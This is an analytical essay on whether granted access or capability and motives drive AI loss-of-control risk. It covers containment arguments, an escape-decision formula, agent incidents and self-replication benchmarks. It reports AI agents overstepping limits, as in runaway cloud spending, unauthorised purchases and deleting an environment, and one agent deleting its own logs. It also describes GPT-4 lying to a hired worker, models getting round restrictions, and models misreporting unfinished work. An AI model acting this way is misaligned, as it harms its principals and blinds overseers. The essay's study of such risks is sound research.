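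OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies, illustrates the difference with a department that processes invoices. Suppose the department's subscription to a document-signing service is about to run out. An employee who notices this realises that renewing it would be a new commitment for the company, and asks a manager. Conventional software stops because renewals are outside its rules. An agent may reason that it needs the service to keep processing invoices, and try to pay for the renewal.

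Ordinary payment controls might not stop an agent from renewing a contract, because the seller could be on the approved list and the price below the limit. But the company asked the agent to process invoices and gave it no authority to sign contracts. The company's conventional software couldn't make this mistake because nobody had written a rule for renewals. When the company replaces that software with an agent, it has to build a safeguard itself.

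OpenAI's example is hypothetical, but experiments have produced similar behaviour. In Goel's first test, the agent needed only to read and write files, but in four of ten runs without safeguards it also used the tool for running arbitrary commands. Agents in the Tencent experiment also broke rules they did not need to break.

Improvising can also prevent accidents. A faulty script that orders another server after every error message will keep ordering them, while an agent might notice the bill and stop. Either can run up a huge bill, and a well-tested script is easier to predict than an agent but not always safer. A company can examine the rules of its invoice software before connecting it to a bank account, but it cannot list every action an agent might take in trying to help.

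The model has only the permissions its account already had, but it can find uses for them that the person who granted them never considered. Whether that counts as "new power" depends on the definition. Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to modify one's environment, and by that standard an agent has more power than a script with the same password.

### Limits that somebody has to set

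The third claim has the most support among people who work in computer security. Goel concludes that many of the risks come from tools with too much authority rather than from new kinds of vulnerability. The journalist Eoin Higgins argues similarly in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* (2026) that OpenAI's agents "were not properly restricted" and followed a logical path to an outside server. Kapoor and Narayanan report in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026) that security practitioners mostly blame such incidents on companies that neglected basic precautions.

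In a related objection, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that talk of rogue agents distracts investigators from how a company designed its systems and what its managers decided. This is a good argument about responsibility, but it is less relevant to the size of the risk, since a company can be entirely to blame for an accident that is also very dangerous.

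An account limits harm only where someone has set a limit. Without a spending cap, charges can continue until a person notices them. A credential meant for a test database may also work on the live one. The claim that "the harm is bounded by the account" is nearly true by definition if it means that an agent can do no more than its accounts permit, at least until the agent obtains another account. The amount of harm possible still depends on how much those accounts permit.

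OpenAI's guide distinguishes an agent's "reachable surface", which is the data and systems it can get to and the actions it can take, from its "effective blast radius", which is the harm that remains possible once the company's controls are in force. For example, an agent might summarise customer complaints and draft replies. If an employee must approve every reply, the agent cannot send a bad one by that route. But it has still read the complaints, and it may be able to disclose them in another way that the company permits.

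It can also be hard to tell how much an account lets an agent do. Goel describes a coding agent that runs in a closed environment but can start the company's release pipeline. The pipeline holds the passwords for the live systems, so the agent can change those systems without direct access to them by writing a script for the pipeline to run. The owner may believe that the agent has very little access. Goel adds that such excess authority is hard to remove without breaking something the agent needs, since a coding agent that cannot run commands is of little use.

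Existing security practices can address many of these problems, and Narayanan and Kapoor recommend several: applying least privilege, stopping operations automatically when a system crosses a safety threshold, and designing actions so that people can reverse them. They have little faith in requiring human approval for every action. This removes much of the benefit of automation, so either reviewers start approving actions without checking them or a less careful competitor wins.

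Their position is therefore closer to the case for limiting access than to a dismissal of it. They describe the fear as being that growing capability will lead to growing power, and growing power to a loss of control. They accept that capability will probably keep increasing, but want to prevent capable systems from acquiring dangerous amounts of power. By contrast, they say, people who worry about superintelligence doubt that anyone can prevent this and concentrate on alignment, which means trying to ensure that powerful systems do not act against human interests.

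*AI as Normal Technology* is more optimistic about how companies behave. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a system would have to prove itself in less critical work long before anyone gave it access to consequential decisions. They imagine a robot whose owner tells it to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If the robot ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, the owner would shut it down and its makers would redesign it, so it would never be given important work.

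That argument depends on organisations widening access slowly and watching what happens. In September 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan admitted that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, had paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies develop and test a model, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking. The concession is significant because early failures in trials, like the robot's in the example, are harmless only if somebody has limited what the system can reach during them.

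They still regard the recent incidents as mainly security problems, and think that known methods would have prevented the one at Hugging Face. But they reject the idea that companies need only apply thirty-year-old techniques to a new kind of program. Controlling more capable agents will take research, usable tools and changes in how companies are run. They are somewhat reassured that the misbehaviour became public while agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done.

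The AI Futures Project's reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, disputes the premise that control can be sufficient without alignment. Kapoor and colleagues also want more than control. In November 2026 they called for a broad range of defences, including alignment, with resilience at the centre, which means preparing society to absorb harm and recover from it. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed at which people and organisations change limits how fast AI affects society. An agent with a company's credentials is a partial exception, because it can make its first mistake before the rest of the economy has adapted.

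The objection is right that no single call need cause alarm, but a sequence of such calls can still do harm. A filter that examines requests one at a time could approve every step that led to the publication of the customer list. Goel recommends rules that cover an operation from end to end, and OpenAI advises companies to check that whole chains of actions stay within the agent's task. For the slow sales report, such a check would have to track where the customer data went, because the agent's request to make the folder public no longer mentioned customers.

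## The view that capability and motives matter more than granted access

Rules that follow customer data through a chain of requests work only while the agent stays within the systems they cover. Many people who take loss of control seriously doubt that a very capable agent would stay within those systems, so they would rather work on capability and motives than on access.

### Getting access that nobody granted

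The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky takes this doubt furthest. His *AGI Ruin*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded, lists reasons to expect that AI far smarter than people would kill everyone. He writes that such a system could become overwhelmingly powerful through "any medium-bandwidth channel of causal influence". He expects the same result whether people authorise the system to build molecular machines or it reaches the internet without permission and pays somebody to put the ingredients together.

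*On Controllability of AI* (2020) also concludes that powerful AI is uncontainable. It quotes an earlier work as saying that researchers generally seem to think "confinement is impossible to successfully maintain". Agreement among theorists is weak evidence here, because none of them could test confinement on a superintelligence (an AI far better than people at nearly every intellectual task).

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), by Alfonseca and colleagues, attempts a mathematical proof. It runs roughly as follows:

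1. To contain any AI safely, people need a checker that takes a program and its input and reports whether running the program will harm anyone.
2. Take any computation, and write a program that runs it and then harms people if it ever finishes.
3. A correct report on that program would reveal whether the computation finishes.
4. Alan Turing proved that no procedure can answer that question for every computation, so no such checker can exist.

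The proof rules out only a checker that is right about every possible program. A cautious operator can do without one by running only programs that can be shown to be safe, though this means refusing some harmless programs too. The same reasoning also rules out a perfect test of whether a program will always behave as its makers want, so the proof gives no reason to work on motives instead of access.

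In *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith worries that an advanced system might use strategies people could not have thought of, or could not recognise as harmful while they were under way. People cannot block a strategy in advance if they don't know it exists. Carlsmith quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's prediction, "sooner or later, it will out", about a confined superintelligence.

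Carlsmith points out that oversight can fail even when reviewers would recognise a bad action, because they may be too slow or too few to check everything. Suppose a company reviews a random 10% of an agent's actions. If a harmful plan takes 50 actions, the chance that reviewers see none of them is about 0.5%. If a more capable agent needs only five, the chance is 59%.

Stix and colleagues accept much of this view, although they favour limiting access. They consider it plausible that far more advanced systems will "meaningfully persuade or compel humans to concede more affordances and permissions", or get round the limits in ways nobody can foresee. They say their framework may not work in the longer run. Limits on access could therefore fail against the systems people have most reason to fear.

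The argument risks becoming circular if "dangerous" means "able to get round any limit", because limits then fail against dangerous systems by definition. A review in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, calls it an open question whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and says that Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares have not settled it. Many systems could presumably do serious damage with the right password but could not steal it from a well-run company, so whether they are given it matters a great deal. However, a system does not need to be superintelligent to take access. Anthropic (2026) has described four incidents in which its Claude models got into outside companies' real systems.

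### The trusted employee

A company may give a senior engineer a payment card, keys to the building and administrator rights to its servers. The engineer could do enormous damage with these but almost certainly won't. If an AI system were as dependable, the argument goes, taking away its payment card would make it less useful without making it much safer.

In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith looks for ways AI developers could shape a system's motives so that it behaves well even where "successful rogue behavior is a genuine option". His notes on *Option control* describe the reverse case, in which a system's motives would be irrelevant to preventing a takeover because none of its options had any real chance of leading to one. Perfect motives or perfect limits on its options would each be enough, so the practical question is how well either works when it is imperfect.

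Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) assesses the risk from Claude Mythos Preview partly by considering the model's motives. Anthropic's staff were using the model as an autonomous agent in research, model training and security. It could not manage access controls, but it had the opportunity to take most of the harmful actions that Anthropic examined, so the company "cannot rely solely on limited affordances". Anthropic reasoned that the model would cause harm only if it attempted a harmful action and succeeded. It used evidence about the model's alignment to judge whether it would make an attempt, and evidence about monitoring and security to judge whether an attempt would succeed. It rated the overall risk as very low, but higher than for earlier models.

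Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reported that Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model to date but also said it probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk. The company compared the model to an experienced mountaineering guide, who may be more careful than a novice but leads clients into more dangerous places.

In its report on the model's testing, Anthropic attributed the risk to the model's greater capability and the new uses this made possible. Reckless or destructive actions had become rarer, but their consequences tended to be worse. If such actions become half as common but each does three times as much damage, total damage rises by half. A model with better motives can therefore pose a greater risk if a company responds by giving it harder work and more freedom.

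It is also hard to know when a system has earned this trust. Anthropic tested an early version of Mythos Preview for 24 hours before letting staff use it in their agent tools. The testers found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. The most worrying behaviour appeared only later, during monitored use inside the company. A new employee's probation can miss problems too, but a bad hire is only one person, while a company might be running thousands of copies of a model, all with the same flaws.

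One of Anthropic's findings supports working on motives. Through monitoring, Anthropic found attempts to get round restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the model's outputs, most commonly when the model lacked access that its task required or when a fault stopped it from finishing. A limit that is too tight may therefore lead an agent to look for another way in, whereas an agent with better motives would stop and ask.

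### Influence through text alone

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that removing an AI's tools does not remove its influence. In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, written to accompany their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they imagine a superintelligence that is allowed to talk to only one person, Alice. Her employers hope to get miraculous new technology from it. To build that technology, Alice has to carry out many steps that she doesn't fully understand, so the system can act in the world through her.

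Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a confined AI system would not need to trick a person into letting it out, though they think it probably could. Any channel wide enough to be very useful, they argue, is also wide enough to be dangerous, because there are no "hands that can be wielded only for good purposes". A computer buried in concrete would be safe, but nobody could use it to cure cancer. They conclude that alignment could work in principle, but that extracting good results from a confined, unaligned system probably could not.

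In the best-known test of persuasion, a human played the AI. According to The Spectator, Yudkowsky posed as a confined AI in online chats in 2002 and had two hours to persuade a gatekeeper to release him. At least two gatekeepers released him, despite warnings that the "AI" was dangerous. The chats were private, so outsiders cannot judge what persuaded them, and the gatekeepers knew that nothing would actually escape. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* suggests that the experiment may have helped convince early AI safety researchers that containment was a dead end. If so, it had far more influence than such weak evidence justified.

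The argument about Alice depends on how much she asks for, not on that experiment. A system that answers only yes or no to questions about bridge designs can do little to mislead an engineer, who can also check its answers. A system that supplies plans for a machine nobody understands has much more influence. Most uses of AI fall somewhere in between. A developer may run code that a model wrote without reading all of it, and another AI agent may act on a model's message without any person seeing it.

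When a person has to act, they can refuse, wait or ask a colleague. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?*, a summary of their work for the US research organisation RAND, Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue that an AI could not be certain of persuading people, and that trying would make detection more likely. They suggest requiring several people to approve sensitive actions. If a system had a 30% chance of persuading each of three approvers independently, it would persuade all three less than 3% of the time. In all other cases, at least one approver could raise the alarm. The protection would be much weaker if one message could fool all three.

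### What imperfect limits still do

Yudkowsky and Soares are mostly concerned with whether a safeguard can hold permanently. Vermeer and Heitzenrater set a lower standard and suggest that safeguards might "deny, delay, and expose" harmful actions even by a superintelligence, and so give people time to respond.

Vermeer and Heitzenrater give the example of two people exchanging a message that an AI is trying to read. As the AI becomes more capable, they move their keys offline, shield their equipment and adopt stronger encryption. They then use a one-time pad, a random key that is as long as the message and used only once. Without the key, every message of that length fits the intercepted text equally well, so no amount of intelligence can reveal which one they sent. The AI might still persuade someone to hand over the key. Vermeer and Heitzenrater present this as a hypothesis to test, and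 protecting one secret message is very different from the case of an agent that has to do useful work for thousands of people.

Limits can also affect whether a system tries to escape control at all. Carlsmith compares a system's best "rogue" option with its best cooperative one. Suppose it values a successful escape at *S*, a failed attempt at *F* and cooperation at *C*, and its chance of success is *p*. If it weighs these up, it will try to escape when

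*pS* + (1 − *p*)*F* > *C*.

With *S* = 100, *F* = 0 and *C* = 20, the system will try to escape if its chance of success, *p*, is above 20%. Limits that cut *p* from 30% to 10% would make it cooperate without changing its motives. If training reduced *S* to 15, it would cooperate even if success were certain. Carlsmith also suggests making cooperation more attractive, which raises *C*. A very capable system might be able to raise *p* again, and a reckless one might not weigh these options at all.

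Access limits can be set without a theory of a system's motives, and they reduce harm from faults unrelated to motives. Stix and colleagues call such faults "pure malfunction" and expect them to continue even if researchers solve alignment. In their example, users asked the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 what "SolidGoldMagicarp" meant and got an explanation of the word "distribute". This is merely odd in a chat window, but an agent with a similar fault might order 500 servers when its user asked for five. A spending cap would limit the bill even if the agent was well-meaning. Companies limit spending on trusted employees' cards partly because honest people make mistakes too.

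### Choosing which factor to change

These views can be combined. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. METR judged that they plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make it highly robust. Limited capability therefore kept the risk down, though METR expected that protection to weaken substantially within months.

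Sienicki and Sienicki warn against using a single formula everywhere, such as multiplying capability, propensity and access together, because the importance of each factor depends on how the harm comes about. Multiplication implies that reducing any one factor to zero removes the risk, but it leaves out how access depends on capability. A system's total access is what people granted plus what it took, and a more capable system can take more. Limiting granted access therefore removes most of the danger from a weak system, which has nearly no other access, but might remove very little from a very capable one.

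The most sensible target is therefore the factor that is easiest to change at a given level of capability. For the agents that most companies use today, that is usually access. A company can delete an unnecessary permission in minutes, but it cannot retrain a model that it rents from a developer. The developer can also work on the model's motives, and one improvement benefits every customer.

As systems become more capable, limits on their options rule out more useful work and become harder to enforce. Carlsmith thinks restricting a superintelligence would require superhuman help from AI that people already had good reason to trust. He recommends controlling both motives and options as fully as possible, but wants people to rely heavily on limits only until researchers have a mature science of motives.

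Researchers could help to decide between the two views by giving weaker and stronger models the same tasks, with wide access in some runs and narrow access in others. If well-configured limits reduced harm about as much for the stronger models as for the weaker ones, that would support the view that access matters more. If the benefit shrank because stronger models found other routes or persuaded people to grant more access, that would support the view that capability and motives matter more. The trusted-employee argument would gain support if a well-behaved model did no more harm with wide access than with narrow access over months of varied work, including tasks where breaking a rule would help. Real incidents are harder to interpret, because an agent's escape through a badly configured limit doesn't show whether a well-configured one would have stopped it.

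## What agents with cloud accounts and paid services have done

The simplest evidence about granted access comes from incidents in which someone gave an agent a working account and the agent used it badly, though nobody had attacked the agent and it had not broken in anywhere. Five cases from 2025 and 2026 fit this description. Four involved financial losses, from $31 to a reported $78,000, and the fifth involved an interruption to one of Amazon's own services.

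### The DN42 scan

DN42 is a hobbyist network whose members practise the techniques used to run the internet's backbone. On 9 May 2026, an agent posted a request on the site that hosts the network's registry. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) reproduces the message. The agent wrote that its user wanted it to join and index the network, and that its AWS key would expire the following week. Its instructions barred it from writing code in repositories, so it asked an administrator to register it. The volunteers who run DN42 pointed it to the registration guide and told it to ask its owner for permission.

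Building an index involves scanning, or probing addresses to see which ones respond. DN42's members do this fairly often, and many don't mind. Lan Tian explains that people usually announce a scan first, let others opt out and keep to a reasonable rate.

An operator gave an agent full access to an AWS account, according to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails*. The agent rented five large servers, each with 48 virtual processors, and other equipment to spread traffic between them. It then ran its set-up template repeatedly, which duplicated the whole arrangement. By community estimates, a server costing $5 a month could have done the work. Those estimates presumably exclude the part of the plan that covered a range of about 10³⁶ addresses, which no number of servers could scan.

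The agent cited its own spending as a reason for the volunteers to hurry, although it could have switched its servers off. *An AI Agent Burned $6,531 on AWS to Scan a Hobby Network* (2026), a blog post about the case, quotes it telling them that the servers were "already provisioned and standing by, consuming credits with each passing hour".

After seeing the plan, some of the volunteers gave the agent pointless jobs to waste its AWS budget and its tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge. The agent was therefore not solely responsible for the final bill, although nobody stole the key or broke into the account.

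The operator noticed about a day later, when a $6,531.30 charge reached their card, and shut the agent down. AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894. Both figures come from the operator, who asked DN42's members for cryptocurrency donations to cover the cost. The members knew the operator only by a username, and one had suspected a scam from the first message. The bill is therefore much less well documented than the agent's public conversations.

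The operator concluded that the next agent should have a restricted key and a strict limit on scanning speed, and that "next time a better agent is needed". Either change might have been enough. A key that could start only small servers would have made the plan impossible, and an agent that checked the arithmetic would have dropped most of it. DN42's members responded by restricting the network to real people.

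### Rate times delay

Suppose an agent spends at a constant rate *r*, and *d* is the time between the start of the spending and the moment someone stops it. The loss is then

*L* = *r* × *d*.

If the rate varies, the highest rate multiplied by the delay gives an upper bound. The delay includes the time for a warning to arrive and for a person to read it and find the right switch.

The DN42 agent spent $6,531.30 in roughly 24 hours, an average of about $272 an hour. If an operator had received an alert after the first hour and acted on it immediately, the loss would have been about $272. If the operator had slept through the alert and responded eight hours later, the loss would have been about $2,450. A $100 cap would have stopped the spending after about 22 minutes without anyone having to respond.

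The constant rate is probably a poor approximation, since the duplicates piled up over time. If hourly spending had risen steadily from zero, the first hour would have cost about $11 and the last about $530, and the total would have reached the $100 cap after three hours. The loss would then grow with the square of the delay, so halving the delay would cut the loss by three quarters.

Both calculations assume that the alert or cap registers spending as it happens. InfoQ reports that AWS's billing data can lag by up to 24 hours, so an alert based on it might have reached the operator no sooner than the card charge did. An alert triggered by the launch of a large server could have arrived within minutes.

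### An agent that spent far faster

Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, relays a much faster case from *AI risk and resilience* (2026) by Mandiant, the Google-owned security firm. A global financial company, which he does not name, had an agent look for discrepancies in its accounts and gave it direct access to read and change its billing databases. The agent came upon a corrupted empty value, and the tool it used to format the record failed. The agent kept trying to correct the entry, making more than 15,000 API calls in under an hour at a cost of about $50,000. It also disrupted live transactions.

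Churchill doesn't report who noticed or how. He recommends a limit that the system checks before each call, and a rule that an agent must stop and ask for help when it can't resolve an error. At about $3.30 a call, a limit of 200 calls would have kept the bill to roughly $670. The limit might not have protected the transactions, since even a few calls could have changed the wrong record. To protect them, the company could have let the agent propose corrections but not apply them.

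The same delay costs far more at this speed. The table also includes deliberate spending for comparison. The News International's *OpenAI reveals how much researchers spend on AI coding* (2026) reports that the heaviest users of agents at OpenAI use more than $7,000 worth of tokens a day.

| Spending | Loss or cost after 5 minutes | After 1 hour | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| DN42 agent | $23 | $272 | $6,531 |
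| Heavy user at OpenAI, on purpose | $24 | $292 | $7,000 |
| Accounting agent | $4,200 | $50,000 | $1.2 million |

An hourly alert would have come after the accounting agent had done nearly all its damage, which happened within the first hour, while a $100 spending cap would have taken effect in about seven seconds.

The first two rows are almost the same, although one is an accident and the other is a normal working day. A cloud company that looked only at the rate of spending could not tell them apart. The person who sets the task knows roughly what the result is worth, so they are better placed to choose the cap.

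### The reported $78,000 Codex session

The largest sum, $78,000, is also the least certain. *OpenAI Agent Spends $78,000 Unsupervised, Deletes Logs* (Cross, 2026) reports that on 10 July 2026 a user asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to check the interface of one part of a software product. Codex created 826 further tasks, switched from the model the user had chosen to a more capable one, and went on to work on login systems, security and the release of the software. The user had set no spending cap and got no alert. Cross does not report how long the spending lasted, so the formula cannot be applied.

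The $78,000 is an estimate of what the tokens cost, or about $94 per task, and Cross doesn't name the user. *The Ultra Mode Trade-Off* (2026), a guide to Codex's costs, puts the most expensive kind of session at $30 to $75, so the total is high but not absurd. The token counts are harder to reconcile with that total. Cross reports 147.9 billion tokens for one group of 104 tasks. Even if that group accounted for the full $78,000, the price would be about 53 cents per million tokens, roughly a tenth of the lowest rate that the guide's figures imply. The counters may include text that the agents reread many times at a discount, or count some of it twice.

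Cross also reports that the agent deleted most of its own logs. If it did this to hide what had happened, this would be the most worrying detail in any of the five cases. But it could also have deleted them while tidying up files, and without them it is practically impossible to tell why it did.

Another user lost much less to a similar fault. In *5.6 Custom agent profile + model selector not functioning*, a post on OpenAI's forum, the user describes asking Codex to give work to helper agents that ran on cheaper models, but the helpers all ran on the expensive one. The subscription's five-hour limit stopped the work even though the user was away and the agent had ignored its instructions. When the user came back a couple of hours later, the weekly allowance had fallen from 100% to 69%.

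### When one action does the damage

Rate and delay matter much less when an agent does all its harm in one step, as in the egg purchase that Denton recalls. In February 2025, *Washington Post* columnist Geoffrey Fowler, whose article the NZ Herald republished, asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. The agent needed to log in to his grocery delivery accounts to compare prices. He didn't think about the credit cards saved in those accounts, so he unintentionally gave the agent a way to pay.

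Operator found eggs for $5.99 at a shop with a $20 minimum order, then switched to Instacart and bought a dozen for $13.19. The tip and fees brought the total to $31.43, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028*, though Operator reported $19.68. Fowler learned of the purchase a few minutes later from his credit card app, too late to prevent it. OpenAI acknowledged that Operator should have asked him to confirm and had fallen short of its safeguards. If he had removed his saved cards first, the agent could still have compared prices but could not have spent his money without asking.

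In December 2025, AWS engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, fix a problem without supervision, according to the *Financial Times*. Docker, a software company, dates the newspaper's report to 20 February 2026 and attributes it to four people familiar with the incident. As The Decoder summarises it, Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on. The incident involved no purchase. Engadget covered it under the headline *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. A senior AWS employee told the *Financial Times* that there had been at least two such outages, which were "small but entirely foreseeable".

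Amazon disputes much of this. It attributes the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", and says any developer tool or manual change could have caused the same thing. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customers enquired about it. Amazon calls the report of a second incident entirely false. It nevertheless now requires a colleague's review before anyone gets access to live systems. TechTarget points out that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment.

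The two accounts can both be true. Kiro may have chosen a drastic repair, as the *Financial Times* reported, and a badly configured role may have made that repair possible, as Amazon says. Amazon's defence of its AI is also a strong argument for limiting access, because it implies that the correct permissions would have prevented the interruption whatever the agent tried to do. Its comparison of Kiro with any other developer tool is less convincing, because an ordinary tool with the same role would have deleted the environment only if an engineer had told it to.

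### Early signs, or a different kind of event

All five cases are deviations, and the sums are far below the $1.4 billion threshold that Stix and colleagues use. To reach it, the accounting agent would have had to keep spending at the same rate for more than three years, with someone paying the bills throughout.

The cases confirm part of the argument for limiting access. The individual actions were as simple as the sceptics say, yet they did costly harm before anyone noticed. Narrower access would have prevented or reduced the harm in each case, but this is partly because of how the cases were chosen. When an agent does harm with access people have given it, giving it less will nearly always help. In the deletion of data at the software company PocketOS, however, the agent used a credential it had found.

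There is good reason to doubt that such accidents will simply grow into loss of control. Fears about loss of control mostly concern capable systems, and several of these agents failed because they were not capable enough. A better agent would have known that it could not scan 10³⁶ addresses, or that its fifteen-thousandth attempt to correct a record would fail like the earlier ones.

Runaway spending is also easy to notice, so a system trying to avoid control would have every reason to spend slowly. A $5-a-month server costs only $60 a year. In the formula's terms, the accidents had a high rate and, where the delay is known, a delay of at most a day or so. A system that was hiding would have a very low rate and a very long delay, so its bill would be a poor measure of the danger.

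There is also no good evidence that any of these agents tried to prevent its own shutdown. The DN42 agent stopped when its operator shut it down. Cross (2026), in *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network*, describes how it "resisted shutdown", but the people it ignored were strangers with no authority over it, some of whom were deliberately misleading it. An agent that obeyed any stranger who told it to stop would be easy to sabotage.

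The accidents involved the same weak human oversight as more serious scenarios. Someone granted more access than the task needed, stopped watching, and learned of the problem from a bill or a broken service. Such lapses would help a system with worse motives just as much, and they may be getting more common. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the number of active Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, and that more than 10% of users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week. The share of individual users who set at least one task that would take an experienced person over eight hours rose almost tenfold. Longer tasks and more agents per person probably mean longer delays before anyone checks on them.

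The incidents seem to be early signs of poor supervision, and only weak evidence about whether agents will try to escape supervision. An agent that reached a spending cap and looked for another card would be stronger evidence, as would one that started new servers after its owner had shut down the old ones.

### How far to trust the record

Five cases among the millions of tasks that agents now carry out cannot give a rate of failure. People write about surprising bills but rarely about an agent that rented one small server, finished its work and shut the server down. The funniest cases also spread furthest. The DN42 story drew hundreds of comments on the forum Hacker News, where one reader could not tell whether it was real or performance art. *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) takes its headline from the accounting agent, although the article is largely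 about attackers.

People also introduce errors when they retell a story. Cross's article on DN42 identifies Lan Tian as the operator who received the bill, but Lan Tian was a member of the network who wrote about the incident.

People were getting surprise cloud bills long before they used agents. *AWS Bill Shock Preventer* (Jamison, 2026), a page AWS published for start-ups, calls them one of the most common pain points for such companies. *How a 4-Hour Overnight Fine-Tune for My Boyfriend* (Wang) describes a £11,550 Google cloud bill for an overnight fine-tuning job that involved no agent. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), criminals who use stolen access to AI models have left victims with much larger bills, of hundreds of thousands of dollars. To show that agents increase such losses, someone would have to compare the losses of people who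 use agents with those of similar people who don't.

Other distortions make the problem look smaller than it is. Companies have little reason to publicise their own accidents. The accounting case became public without the company's name, and the Amazon case came from unnamed sources. Cross cites a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, in which most enterprises running agents reported at least one agent-related incident in the previous year. More than a third of the incidents caused direct financial loss. The survey covers far more organisations than the anecdotes do, though "incident" is a very broad term.

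A company that tracks only the average cost of its agents could miss the few that use far more than the rest. Relux Works' *Why Codex burns a weekly limit in a day* examined 3,808 Codex sessions and found that 52 of them had used half of all the input tokens. Those 52 ran in a mode that keeps restarting the model until it reaches a goal, and on average they used about 72 times as many input tokens as the others.

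People stopped the agent in every one of these cases. That is the most reassuring part of the record but probably also the least reliable, because a case is recorded only when somebody notices it, and noticing it usually leads them to stop the agent. An agent that spent a few dollars a month on a server its owner had forgotten would not appear in the record.

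## Whether an agent could pay for itself and copy itself

A forgotten agent runs only as long as its owner's payment card works. To keep running after that, it would need its own income. With one, it could also rent more computers and run copies of itself on them. Cancelling one key would then no longer stop it, because some copies could keep running while people shut down the others.

The main way paid access could lead to loss of control is through an agent that can both copy itself and cover its own costs. Recent tests suggest that models have become fairly good at copying themselves, but agents that had to earn enough to cover their costs have mostly run out of money.

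### GPT-4 and the hired worker

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, examined whether the model could earn money, set up copies of itself and become harder to shut down if it started with a cloud server, a little money and an account for buying model access. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, the team connected the model to a simple program that let it run code and hand work to copies of itself.

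In one task, the model had to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. It contacted a worker on TaskRabbit, a site where people hire others for odd jobs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

A researcher operated the website for the model, so the model acted less independently than many retellings suggest. The episode is still an early example of using money to make up for an ability a model lacked. Overall, the team found GPT-4 ineffective at copying itself and gathering resources.

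METR concluded in 2023 that self-replicating agents were unlikely in the near future because models struggled with long tasks, according to *Найбільшою перешкодою для розвитку ШІ є оплата обчислень* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian article about computing costs as an obstacle to rogue agents. METR also warned that once a system could replicate, limiting what it could do might be much harder.

### What RepliBench measured

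In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested each part of the problem separately. In *RepliBench*, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues gave five leading models 86 tasks in 20 families. The tests ran in a sandbox (a closed computing environment), with simulated cloud companies and payment services where possible, according to AISI's shorter account, also titled *RepliBench*. The tasks covered four areas.

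| Area | What models could do | Where they struggled |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining resources | Rent suitable servers, send cryptocurrency, sometimes persuade simulated people to give money | Identity checks, which every model failed |
| Obtaining model weights | Copy weights out past simple security | More realistic defences |
| Copying onto new computers | Write programs that spread themselves | Making copies that could make further copies |
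| Persisting | Complete some of the component tasks | Setting up agents that would keep running reliably |

The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on nine when the researchers used only the hardest versions. These scores are higher than the model's success rate on a single attempt, because they measure the chance of at least one success in ten. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds only 6.7% of the time would score 50%. An escaped agent might get ten tries at renting a server, but perhaps only one at getting past security that raises an alarm when an attempt fails.

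Because the stages also have to work in sequence, AISI cautions that a model that passes them all might still fail to replicate itself. It concludes only that a model that fails some of them probably can't. The scores could also be too low, because some models refused a task after noticing that their surroundings were simulated, and some reported finishing work that they had not started.

AISI reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the 20 families, while two models passed 60% by summer 2025. Models were still best at obtaining computers and money and worst at copying themselves and staying in place. Apart from identity checks, paying for a server was among the easier tasks in the simulation. But the simulation had no real customers, so it couldn't show whether an agent could keep earning the money to pay for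 the server.

### Copying from machine to machine

By 2026, models could do much more of the copying in a single run. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) at the AI safety nonprofit Palisade Research told AI agents to break into a second computer and set up a working model there. They counted a run as a success if the new copy answered requests. The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they copied those of Qwen3.5, a Chinese model that anyone can download.

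Air and colleagues left out runs in which a model refused the task. The last column below counts those runs as failures instead.

| Model | Success when it did not refuse | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 33% | 15% |
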